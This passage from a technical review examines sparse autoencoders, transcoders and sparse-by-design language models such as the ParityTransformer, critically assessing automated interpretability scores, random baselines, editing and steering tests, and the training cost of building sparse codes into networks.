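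Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its objective, which requires it to reproduce what the layer does, whereas an SAE can use any atoms that rebuild the output. This explanation would fit the results of training through a frozen network's later layers, where the loss also changed which atoms the dictionary contained. But the encoder may explain part of the gap. The transcoder receives the layer's input, and the neurons compute their activity from that input in exactly the way its encoder does, with one linear step followed by TopK. The SAE receives only the sum of eight vectors and has to identify them among 8,192 overlapping ones, which a single step does badly. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test an SAE with a better encoder.

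Transcoders don't always recover more features than SAEs. On Tang and colleagues' artificial data, a transcoder recovered 23.6% of the features, against 84.9% for the TopK SAE. The output in this test was a linear function of the same features as the input, so the transcoder didn't have the advantage of matching a real layer's computation.

### Sparse predictors across many tasks

All these methods look for factors that make the code sparse. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, look instead for factors that make the predictors sparse. They assume that many tasks share the same m factors, $f(x)$, and that each task t depends on only a few of them:

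$$\text{prediction for task } t = W^{(t)} f(x)$$

Most columns of $W^{(t)}$ are zero, and the non-zero columns correspond to the factors the task uses. The training data contain inputs and labels for many tasks but not the factors or the weights. The learner fits one representation $\hat f$ for all tasks and a separate weight matrix for each.

Without a sparsity condition, the tasks can't determine the factors. For any invertible matrix A, the representation $Af(x)$ with weights $W^{(t)}A^{-1}$ gives the same predictions as $f(x)$ with weights $W^{(t)}$. But mixing the factors usually makes the weights less sparse. If one task depends only on factor u and another only on factor v, a representation with entries u + v and u − v needs two weights for each task instead of one.

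The theorem turns this observation into a guarantee. Its main assumptions are:

- The labels depend on the input only through $W^{(t)}f(x)$, and their distribution determines its value.
- The factors vary enough that their values on some m inputs are linearly independent.
- The tasks' weights also vary enough to span all m dimensions, and among tasks that use the same factors, no fixed combination of the weight columns cancels out except by coincidence.
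- For each factor, the tasks that don't use it between them use all the others. In other words, for any two factors, some task uses the first without the second.

Suppose also that the learner has unlimited data and tasks, and that the learned predictor for each task uses no more entries than the true one. Then the best representation is

$$\hat f(x)=P\,C\,f(x)$$

where P reorders the factors and C rescales each of them. Every learned entry then tracks exactly one factor.

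The sparsity here is in the predictors' weights, and every entry of the code can be non-zero on every input. In a hierarchy such as dogs and labradors, one task may be to recognise dogs and another to recognise labradors. If the two factors have separate entries, each task needs one weight. The absorbed code also needs one weight to recognise labradors, but it needs two to recognise dogs. Sparse predictors therefore favour separate entries, while a sparse code favours absorption.

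The guarantee depends on the choice of tasks. For example, if the task were to recognise dogs other than labradors, the absorbed code would need one weight and the separate entries two. The theorem also assumes that the learner is given the number of factors each task uses, whereas a practical method has to rely on a penalty. A single task cannot meet the last assumption when there is more than one factor to find, because there is no second task that uses some of the factors without the others. The guarantee therefore does not cover the supervised dictionaries trained on one set of digit labels or an SAE trained with one news-topic classifier.

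## Do interpretability scores show that sparse codes can be read?

Nobody has a list of the true factors in a large language model, so researchers can't check an SAE by comparing its atoms with them, as they can with artificial data. They score its entries instead, usually by testing whether a person or another language model can identify when an entry is active. Trained SAEs get high scores. But SAEs with partly random weights also score fairly well, as do SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing, so it matters a good deal what each score measures.

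### Describing when an entry is active

To get a human rating, researchers show someone the passages on which an entry is largest and ask what the passages have in common. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showed a rater ten passages per entry. The rater called an entry superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as one word or a punctuation mark, conceptual if it responded to something broader such as a topic, and uninterpretable if there was no clear pattern. Such ratings are slow and cover only an entry's strongest examples.

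The automated score replaces the rater with language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compute it as follows:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the entry is largest.
2. Have a language model write a short description of the entry, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 on which the entry is active at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it isn't.
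4. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, which predicts for each passage whether the entry is active.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing earns 0.5. Because the entry is active in half of the test passages, a high score is a poor guide to how well the description would work on ordinary text. Suppose an entry is active in one ordinary passage in a hundred, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the passages where it is active and 90% of those where it is not, for a score of 0.9. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out 90 of the 100 where the entry is active and 990 of the others, so only about one pick in twelve would be right.

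The random passages are also easy to rule out. If an entry for labradors is described as "dogs", hardly any of 50 random passages will mention another breed, so "dogs" scores nearly as well as "labradors". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reserves its highest grade of evidence for descriptions that pass tests with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right ones but shouldn't activate the entry.

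### The early results

Much of the positive evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. They focused on entries for easily defined sets of tokens, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, so they could calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the entry was active.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, using SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Abstract concepts are harder to detect in text than Arabic letters, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four entries, from 0 (the entry's description is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly fits the activating text). Strong activations fitted the descriptions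 very well, and weak ones less so. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, was weakly active on other bridges and tourist sites. The four entries aren't typical, because they were chosen for being easy to interpret.

A fairer test compared 100 random SAE entries with 100 random neurons. The entries did significantly better on both the automated score and the 0–3 scale. Templeton and colleagues also read examples for 50 of each and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. The SAE wasn't just relabelling neurons, because 82% of the entries they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

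Their most convincing example came from testing one entry by hand instead of scoring it. The entry seemed to respond to mistakes in computer code, so they wrote cases that could have disproved this. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in a set of English directions. When they raised the entry's value while the model was processing correct code, the model predicted an error message. This kind of checking is much better evidence than an average score, but a person would have to repeat it for each of this SAE's million entries.

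### Passages on which the entry should be active

The examples that activate an entry can't show how often its concept appears without activating it. An entry might be active only on harmful requests and still be inactive on most of them. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring this because unbiased text about a concept is hard to generate.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) present a practical way to measure an entry's sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model 15 short passages that activate the entry and have the model write ten similar ones. The entry's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the entry, so a bad description can't lower the score.

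They applied this to an SAE with about a million entries for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 entries with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair tests, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate an entry with real examples that did activate it. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, and gave 83% of real examples the same rating, so the failures were mostly due to the entries rather than the passages.

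Only 6% of the high-scoring entries failed on half or more of the passages. But Tian and colleagues could test only entries that were active often enough and that stayed active when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. That excluded 79% of the entries in this SAE, probably including many that depend on a long context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, and the automated score would rarely reflect it, because few of the random passages contain the cases that the entry misses.

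### Probes and edits

Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as a profession or the language of a text. Researchers compare each entry's average value on examples with and without the concept, keep the one or five entries that differ most, and train a linear classifier on them. High accuracy means a few entries carry the concept. But the method selects the best entries from tens of thousands, and some will match a concept fairly well by chance. It also gives no information about entries that match none of the tested concepts.

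Causal tests change entries in a code and measure the effect on the model's output. In RAVEL, researchers encode the word "Paris" and replace some entries with those from the code for "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model's output puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Training selects which entries to replace, so the test measures the effect of a well-chosen group, which can score well even if no one can read its entries.

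The effect of an edit also depends on how researchers insert it. If they replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction from the edited code, they remove both the entry and everything the code left out. Suppose the activation is (2, 0.5) and the only active entry is 2, on the atom (1, 0). Setting the entry to zero and using the reconstruction gives (0, 0), so a change in the output might come from losing the 0.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the entry's own contribution from the activation, which gives (0, 0.5).

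### Networks that have learned nothing

If a high score shows that an SAE has found something the network learned, SAEs trained on a network with random weights should score badly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap and colleagues, tests this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the models' weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they replaced each token's usual input vector in a trained model with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

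For 100 entries from each SAE, a judge used a description of the entry to predict whether marked tokens in a passage activated it. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks, so the difference seems to shrink as models get larger.

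The likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An SAE can therefore learn an entry for "the", and "active on the word 'the'" describes it perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as expected if entries there respond to more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks. The automated score didn't reflect this difference.

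This result shows that the structure of the text can produce a high average score even when the network has learned nothing. Descriptions of entries in trained networks may still be correct. Tests based on known structure may do better than these scores. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They caution that chess differs from language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is already rare in the text.

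### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. Their three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, in which the atoms are random and never change, while the encoder learns freely;
- a frozen encoder, in which random directions determine what activates each entry, and only the thresholds and atoms learn;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the atoms start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

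The table gives results for SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 entries, of which about 160 are active per token. "Editing" is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, one entry | Probe, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
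| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on the automated interpretability score, and the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. About 30% of the frozen encoder's entries scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for one-entry probes and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version was trained only three times, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

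The editing score also has a high baseline, because an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes, which is 0 for such an edit, and how often the other facts stay the same, which is 1. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and left the probe at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527. The score barely distinguished a good SAE from a broken one on that model, and the small gap between trained and random versions means little. On the layer in the table, the trained SAE was 0.22 above the baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05.

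The soft-frozen decoder isn't really random either. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction that training selects. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while a random direction in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it can still learn a lot. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a perpendicular component of only 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the one-entry probe score to 0.64, so the scores held up fairly well even with much less freedom.

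The automated score depends only on when an entry is active. The encoder still learns this freely when the decoder is frozen, so a good score in that case isn't surprising. The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline. Its entries respond to random directions in the activations of a trained network, yet some of them still have good descriptions. Each entry is active on average for about one token in 460, when the activation lies unusually far along the entry's direction. Similar pieces of text have similar activations, so the passages that activate an entry will often have something in common.

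The baselines therefore undermine the argument that readable entries must be the network's own features. They don't show that a trained SAE is no better than a random one, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the measures, not SAEs in general. The researchers suggest reporting how much an SAE beats these baselines by on each measure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies a similar control to agreement between random seeds. When compute was limited, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity between entries from different runs was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

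### Neurons as a dictionary

A transformer's MLP blocks contain something like a dictionary, because each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activity. Ye and colleagues treated the activities as code entries and the vectors as dictionary atoms, and compared them with publicly released SAEs for the same block. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active neurons for each token. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Cue removal" is the spurious correlation test from SAEBench.

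| Code | Automated score | Sparse probing | Cue removal | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| All neurons, random network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The SAE's advantage is small except on cue removal, which Ye and colleagues found very unstable. In a blind rating, one author judged 15 of 50 SAE entries interpretable, compared with 14 of 50 neurons and 18 of 50 when only the ten most active neurons counted. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, had 27, though most of these were superficial. The numbers are too small for a firm ranking, but if the network's own neurons are nearly as readable, it isn't obvious what an SAE adds.

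The last column suggests that the SAE's advantage over neurons is a short code that still covers most of what the layer does, and a reader needs both. All 9,216 neurons in the block reproduce the output exactly, but they make a long code. The ten most active neurons make a short code, but it accounts for only 16% of the variance in the output, compared with 70% for the SAE. The interpretability scores don't measure this difference because they test entries one at a time.

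### Readable entries and useful ones

Another check on a score is whether it predicts anything useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's automated score with how well its entries could steer the model. They steered by adding a multiple of an entry's atom to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A judge then graded whether the answer included the entry's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores badly.

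Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the interpretability and steering scores with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

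The agreement weakened as the SAEs became less sparse. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active entries per token, 0.18 among those with 160, and slightly but not significantly negative among those with 520 or more. Wang and colleagues also developed a way to select the entries that most change the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier method, but the agreement between steering and interpretability then disappeared.

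Even a perfect automated score might predict steering only weakly. The score depends on an entry's encoder direction, while steering depends on its atom, and Brzozowski and Chung found that the two can be nearly orthogonal. An entry can therefore detect a concept well but produce it poorly. The weak association is mostly a reason not to use readability scores to choose entries for steering, and is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong.

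### From one entry to the network

A high automated score for an entry supports only the claim that its description separates passages that activate the entry from random passages. To rely on the entry's name, one also needs to know that the entry is inactive on similar cases the name doesn't cover and active on new cases it does cover. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that most high-scoring entries, at least among the simpler ones, are active on new cases that their names cover.

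Drawing conclusions about a whole code is harder. An SAE's average score usually comes from a random sample of its entries, but the entries active in any one code aren't a random sample. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 entries, and ten are active on half of all tokens while the other 990 are each active on 1%. The average code then has about 15 active entries, a third of them from those ten. If nobody can interpret the ten, the average score hardly changes, yet a third of a typical code is unreadable. An SAE can also have a high average score when many of its entries are unclear. The SAE that Ye and colleagues tested had an average automated score of 0.78, but their rater found no clear pattern in 35 of its 50 sampled entries. And a code leaves out part of the activation. Templeton and colleagues say only that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance.

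None of these scores shows how the network computes its output, and even a successful edit may not. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a layer with two coordinates can illustrate. The first coordinate is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but the later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though changing it would affect the later layers. The network therefore gets its answer by some other route. On normal inputs, the activation's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) tracks the answer perfectly, so an entry that measures it would get an excellent score. Copying that component from a "yes" input into a "no" input changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second coordinate is now active, the output can switch to "yes", even though the network never used this direction to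 reach its answer.

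## Can a language model be trained with sparse codes inside it?

A dictionary trained after the network can have readable entries that play no part in how the network reaches its answer. Designers can try to avoid this by building the sparse code into the network and training the other layers around it. Because the code limits how much information passes through it, the network takes longer to train, is less accurate, or both. Several groups have built such language models since 2022, nearly all of them small by current standards.

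### Two early attempts

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, to replace the usual activation function in MLP blocks. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the strongest neuron almost entirely suppresses the others. If the values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two active neurons each output 0.37. Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore weakens it, which encourages the network to give each feature its own neuron.

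However, 0.04 isn't zero, and the weights in later layers can scale it up again. A feature spread over many weakly active neurons can still affect the output, and someone who looks only at each neuron's strongest examples would probably miss it. Korznikov and colleagues report that SoLU's designers recognised this problem, noting that lower average activity can hide neurons with several meanings instead of removing them. SoLU made some features easier to see but others harder to see.

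Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, instead set a hard limit on the number of active codes. They fine-tuned transformers with a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes, in each layer. The layer picks the few codes closest to its activation and passes on their sum in place of the activation. Each code is either in the sum or left out, so none is faintly active. Language models with up to 410 million parameters lost only a modest amount of performance. Some codes stood for recognisable things, such as months of the year, and switching codes on could change the topic of the generated text.

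### A dictionary computed from a formula

Putting a large learned dictionary in every layer takes a lot of memory. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers grows to 4.5 billion parameters if each layer has its own SAE with 32,768 atoms. Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer, from July 2026, computes each atom from its index when needed, so it doesn't have to store a dictionary.

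The larger version of the model has a state of 2,048 coordinates. The first 2,048 atoms are the coordinate axes. In the other 32,768 atoms, every coordinate is either 1/√2048 or −1/√2048. To find the sign at one coordinate, the program writes the atom's number in binary, keeps only the digits selected by a fixed mask for that coordinate, and counts the ones. The sign is plus if the count is even and minus if it is odd. For atom 13, or 1101 in binary, the mask 0101 keeps two ones and gives a plus, while the mask 0110 keeps one and gives a minus. The masks for the whole dictionary take up only 2,048 rows of 22 binary digits.

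Mack and colleagues took the masks from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that the atoms are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of two sign atoms is the number of coordinates where their signs agree, minus the number where they differ, divided by 2,048. With these masks any two atoms agree on between 979 and 1,069 coordinates, close to half. For a state of d coordinates, the coherence μ of the dictionary satisfies

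$$\mu\le\frac{2}{\sqrt d}+\frac1d$$

which is about 0.045 here. That is roughly twice the lowest coherence that any dictionary of this size could have, so the formula gives up little in this respect. But the guarantee doesn't make the codes unique. Donoho and Elad's theorem would cover at most 11 active entries at this coherence, and the ParityTransformer has 48. Since the MLP receives only the weighted sum of the atoms, it would respond in the same way to any other code with the same sum.

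The atoms have no meaning until the rest of the network learns to place useful features along them. The only learned values in the dictionary modules are about 0.9 million biases, according to *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B*, the larger version's model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The card also describes an entry's positive and negative values as unrelated in meaning, so a reader needs up to two descriptions per entry.

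Comparing every token's state with 32,768 atoms would still be slow, so the encoder selects entries in two stages:

1. It keeps 16 of the 2,048 axis entries.
2. Each of these 16 parents brings in up to 256 candidates from the second level. The encoder scores these candidates, at most 4,096 in all, and keeps 32.

A second-level entry stays at zero if none of its parents is among the 16, even if it would suit the input well. The hierarchy is therefore built into the design, and whether it matches any hierarchy in the language depends on what the network learns.

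Mack and colleagues also tried moving the code from before the MLP to before attention, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens. The prediction loss was similar, but they found the entries qualitatively less interpretable.

### The interpretability tax

The interpretability tax is the extra training an interpretable design needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an ordinary network. Mack and colleagues measured how much text each kind of model needed to reach about the same prediction loss, and how much longer the ParityTransformer took per token on the same hardware. Multiplying the ratio of text needed by the ratio of time per token gives a rough estimate of how much longer the ParityTransformer takes to train to that loss.

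| Parameters | Tokens, ordinary model | Tokens, ParityTransformer | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of time per token | Estimated ratio of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 9.4 | 1.47 | 14 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8 |

Most of the training overhead comes from needing more text, not from slower computation per token. Learned TopK dictionaries in every layer would have taken 3.15 times as long per token as the ordinary model at the larger size. With a third level of entries, the TopK version didn't fit in memory in the standard training set-up.

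The ParityTransformer performs worse than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. *vanilla-large-20B*, a model card that the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote from its own measurements, describes an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all 20 billion tokens. That model's loss was 2.542, compared with 2.796 for the ParityTransformer. This difference of 0.254 makes the ParityTransformer's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, 29% higher. At the smaller size, the ParityTransformer's loss was 0.314 higher than that of the ordinary model in *vanilla-small-20B*, which makes its perplexity 37% higher.

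The card for the larger model also gives a token ratio of about 3.7, well below the 6.7 in the table, because the two ordinary models had different training schedules. Training usually ends with a period in which the steps get smaller and the loss drops quickly. Mack and colleagues planned their ordinary model's run to end at 3 billion tokens, so it had been through this period when it was measured. The run on the card was still taking full-sized steps when its loss fell below the ParityTransformer's, at 5.4 billion tokens. The 6.7 figure is fairer because it compares the ParityTransformer, which had completed its schedule, with an ordinary model that had done the same.

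Neither ratio shows whether the ParityTransformer would ever reach the ordinary model's final loss of 2.542, or how much text it would need to do so. The tax was smaller for the larger model on all these measures, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to predict the tax for a model a hundred times larger. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* reports a small, constant tax for a model with human-interpretable concepts built in, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

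Mack and colleagues tested steering, editing and the benchmark scores on a second 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer, which they trained with two additional loss terms, one for reconstruction and one for variance. After 20 billion tokens, its loss was 0.289 above the ordinary model's, so the gap for the model whose readability they measured is somewhat larger than in the headline figures.

### Comparison with post hoc dictionaries

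Mack and colleagues compared this second model with TopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on an ordinary model that had about the same loss. The ordinary model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, so some differences between the codes could come from the amount of training text rather than the design.

On sparse probing, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802, slightly better than the TopK SAE (0.786) and the Matryoshka SAE (0.769). Its automated interpretability score was 0.796, lower than those of the TopK SAE (0.859) and the Matryoshka SAE (0.891). That is a drawback if the aim is entries that a person can read, although the limits of that score apply here too.

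The ParityTransformer showed almost no absorption, and both SAEs showed more. Part of the reason is probably that no two of its atoms overlap by more than 0.045, which rules out the absorbed dictionary in the labrador example, where two atoms had an inner product of 0.71. But the network could still learn to represent labradors with one entry and all other dogs with another, nearly orthogonal one. The "dog" entry would then still be inactive for labradors, even though no atom had absorbed another.

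Two other scores appear to favour the SAEs strongly. On one, the ParityTransformer scored 0.060, against 0.175 for TopK and 0.398 for Matryoshka. On the other, it scored 0.001, against 0.080 and 0.275. These are most likely the tests that try to remove a concept or a misleading cue by setting entries to zero. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* also found Matryoshka SAEs to be the best of seven designs on those tests. If so, removing the few entries most closely linked to a concept hardly affected that concept in the ParityTransformer. Mack and colleagues note that the benchmark's designers advise against these tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, because the results are noisy.

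### Changing an answer by editing entries

Mack and colleagues regard editing as the stronger test, because it shows whether the entries control the model's answers. They used three tasks that earlier research on circuits had studied:

- naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to";
- choosing a pronoun after "The nurse said that";
- completing a year in "The war lasted from 1732 to 17".

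Mack and colleagues paired each prompt with a second prompt that had a different answer, for example by replacing "nurse" with "mechanic". They then edited the first prompt's code one entry at a time, always choosing the edit that brought the rebuilt activation closest to the second prompt's. After one, two or four edits, the ParityTransformer switched to preferring the second answer more often than the ordinary model did with any of four kinds of SAE. Its lead was smallest on the recipient task, which they attribute to that task's dependence on attention.

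The test's design may explain some of this lead. Replacing one active entry with another counted as one edit in the ParityTransformer but two in an SAE, where setting the old entry to zero and activating the new one were separate edits. Because the test allowed only one to four edits, this difference could matter a good deal.

The choice of layer may also have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Mack and colleagues chose the layer for each model by replacing a component's output at every token and measuring the effect on the answer. For pronouns and years, this gave layer 1 of the ordinary model and layers 6 and 10 of the ParityTransformer. But they edited only at the last token. At layer 1, much of the information about the nurse may still be at the word "nurse", so editing at the final "that" would do little, however good the dictionary was. On the recipient task they edited both models at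 layer 11, and the difference was smaller.

The edited reconstruction also replaced the entire state of the last token after the chosen layer, so an answer could change because the code had left something out. A trial with an unedited reconstruction would have measured this effect. Only 17 to 23 pairs of prompts were usable on the year task, so a single pair changed the success rate by four to six percentage points. The experiment suggests that the ParityTransformer's entries are easier to edit, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of training the network around them.

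Steering gave a similar result. A language model rated how far the text had shifted towards a chosen concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. The highest average was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the ordinary model, so both shifts were small. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed more fluent as the steering grew stronger. However, the two models were steered differently, at every layer of the ParityTransformer and at one layer of the ordinary model, because each worked better that way.

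### What bypasses the code

Mack and colleagues say that no hidden channel lets anything outside the code influence an MLP's computation. At any one layer this is correct, because the MLP's only input is the sum of the active atoms. It is not true of the network as a whole. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

$$h=x+\text{Attn}(x),\qquad x'=h+\text{MLP}(Dz)$$

where z is the sparse code of h. The code replaces h only inside the MLP. The sum that produces x′ still contains the original h.

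Suppose h is (2, 0.5) and the code keeps only the first coordinate, so the MLP receives (2, 0). If the MLP outputs (1, 0), the layer passes on (3, 0.5). The next layer's attention and the final step that turns the state into predictions both receive the 0.5, even though it was never in the code. Attention can therefore copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end and increase that name's probability without the name ever appearing in a code. The model seems to do the recipient task largely this way. A later MLP can also respond to the 0.5 if attention first moves it into a direction that the later code keeps.

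The code could also carry more information than its entries' names describe. Choosing 16 of 2,048 entries and then 32 of 4,096 candidates can encode about 400 bits, even before counting the entries' values. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes only 16 bits. The bottleneck therefore limits the number of active entries much more than the amount of information they can carry.

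A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report from a related project, explains how a network could exploit this. Suppose two entries are often active together. The values (10, 0) could mean "dog", (0, 10) "cat" and (10, 10) "bird". Anyone who studied only the first entry would see it active for both dogs and birds. Training on prediction encourages such combinations because each additional meaning can slightly reduce the loss. The commenter suggests training towards a fixed target instead, such as a larger model's predictions, so that the network gains less from encoding more meanings.

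The project's researcher proposed checking for this by comparing how often units are active together with how often they would be if they were independent. That would find candidates but also flag harmless pairs, such as "dog" and "labrador" entries, which are active together far more often than chance even when each has one clear meaning. A better check would test whether the pair predicts something that neither entry's own meaning explains.

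### Making the neurons themselves sparse

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer needs no separate dictionary, because its MLP neurons serve as the entries of the sparse code and their output weights serve as the atoms. Only eight neurons are active per layer. All the weights, including the atoms, are trained on the prediction objective, so this is joint training in a fuller sense than in the ParityTransformer.

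Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from the sparse network, and the automated score averaged 0.866. Ordinary networks scored 0.605 when matched on prediction loss and 0.667 when matched on number of neurons. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sparsity rather than from the larger number of neurons.

The sparse network matched the loss of an ordinary network with 1,024 neurons per layer, but had eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of varying width and sparsity, and found that width affected the loss more than sparsity did. Their fitted formula predicts that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the same loss requires only about 2.3 times as many total neurons.

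They also tested how compressing a sparse layer affects its readability by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each sparse neuron's activity corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the new layer, and each new neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One new neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This supports superposition as an explanation for neurons with several meanings, although the experiment itself imposed the compression.

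Individual predictions depended on few neurons. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons were set to zero. The 11 included neurons for the preceding words, one for hunger and several that promoted verbs or the word "eat". Setting only those 11 to zero left a fifth of the original probability. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95%, and the median number required was 12.

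Twelve neurons are few enough to read, but they aren't the whole computation, because attention still ran in full. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons in this small model mostly respond to surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that a model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. We don't yet know whether neurons would stay this clear in a model that had to learn such things.

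### Mixtures of small experts

Many large language models already use a form of sparsity for efficiency. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router's choice resembles a sparse code, except that each active entry switches on a whole network instead of adding a fixed vector.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied this in toy models that had to store and rebuild 100 artificial features. They divided 20 hidden dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, the model packed fewer features into each dimension, approaching one feature per dimension. An ordinary network with 20 dimensions used more superposition and had a lower reconstruction error, though the difference became small with many experts. Chaudhari and colleagues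 call the models with less superposition "more monosemantic", but they measured only the overlap between features. Even when features don't overlap, a neuron can respond to several of them if their directions don't line up with the neurons.

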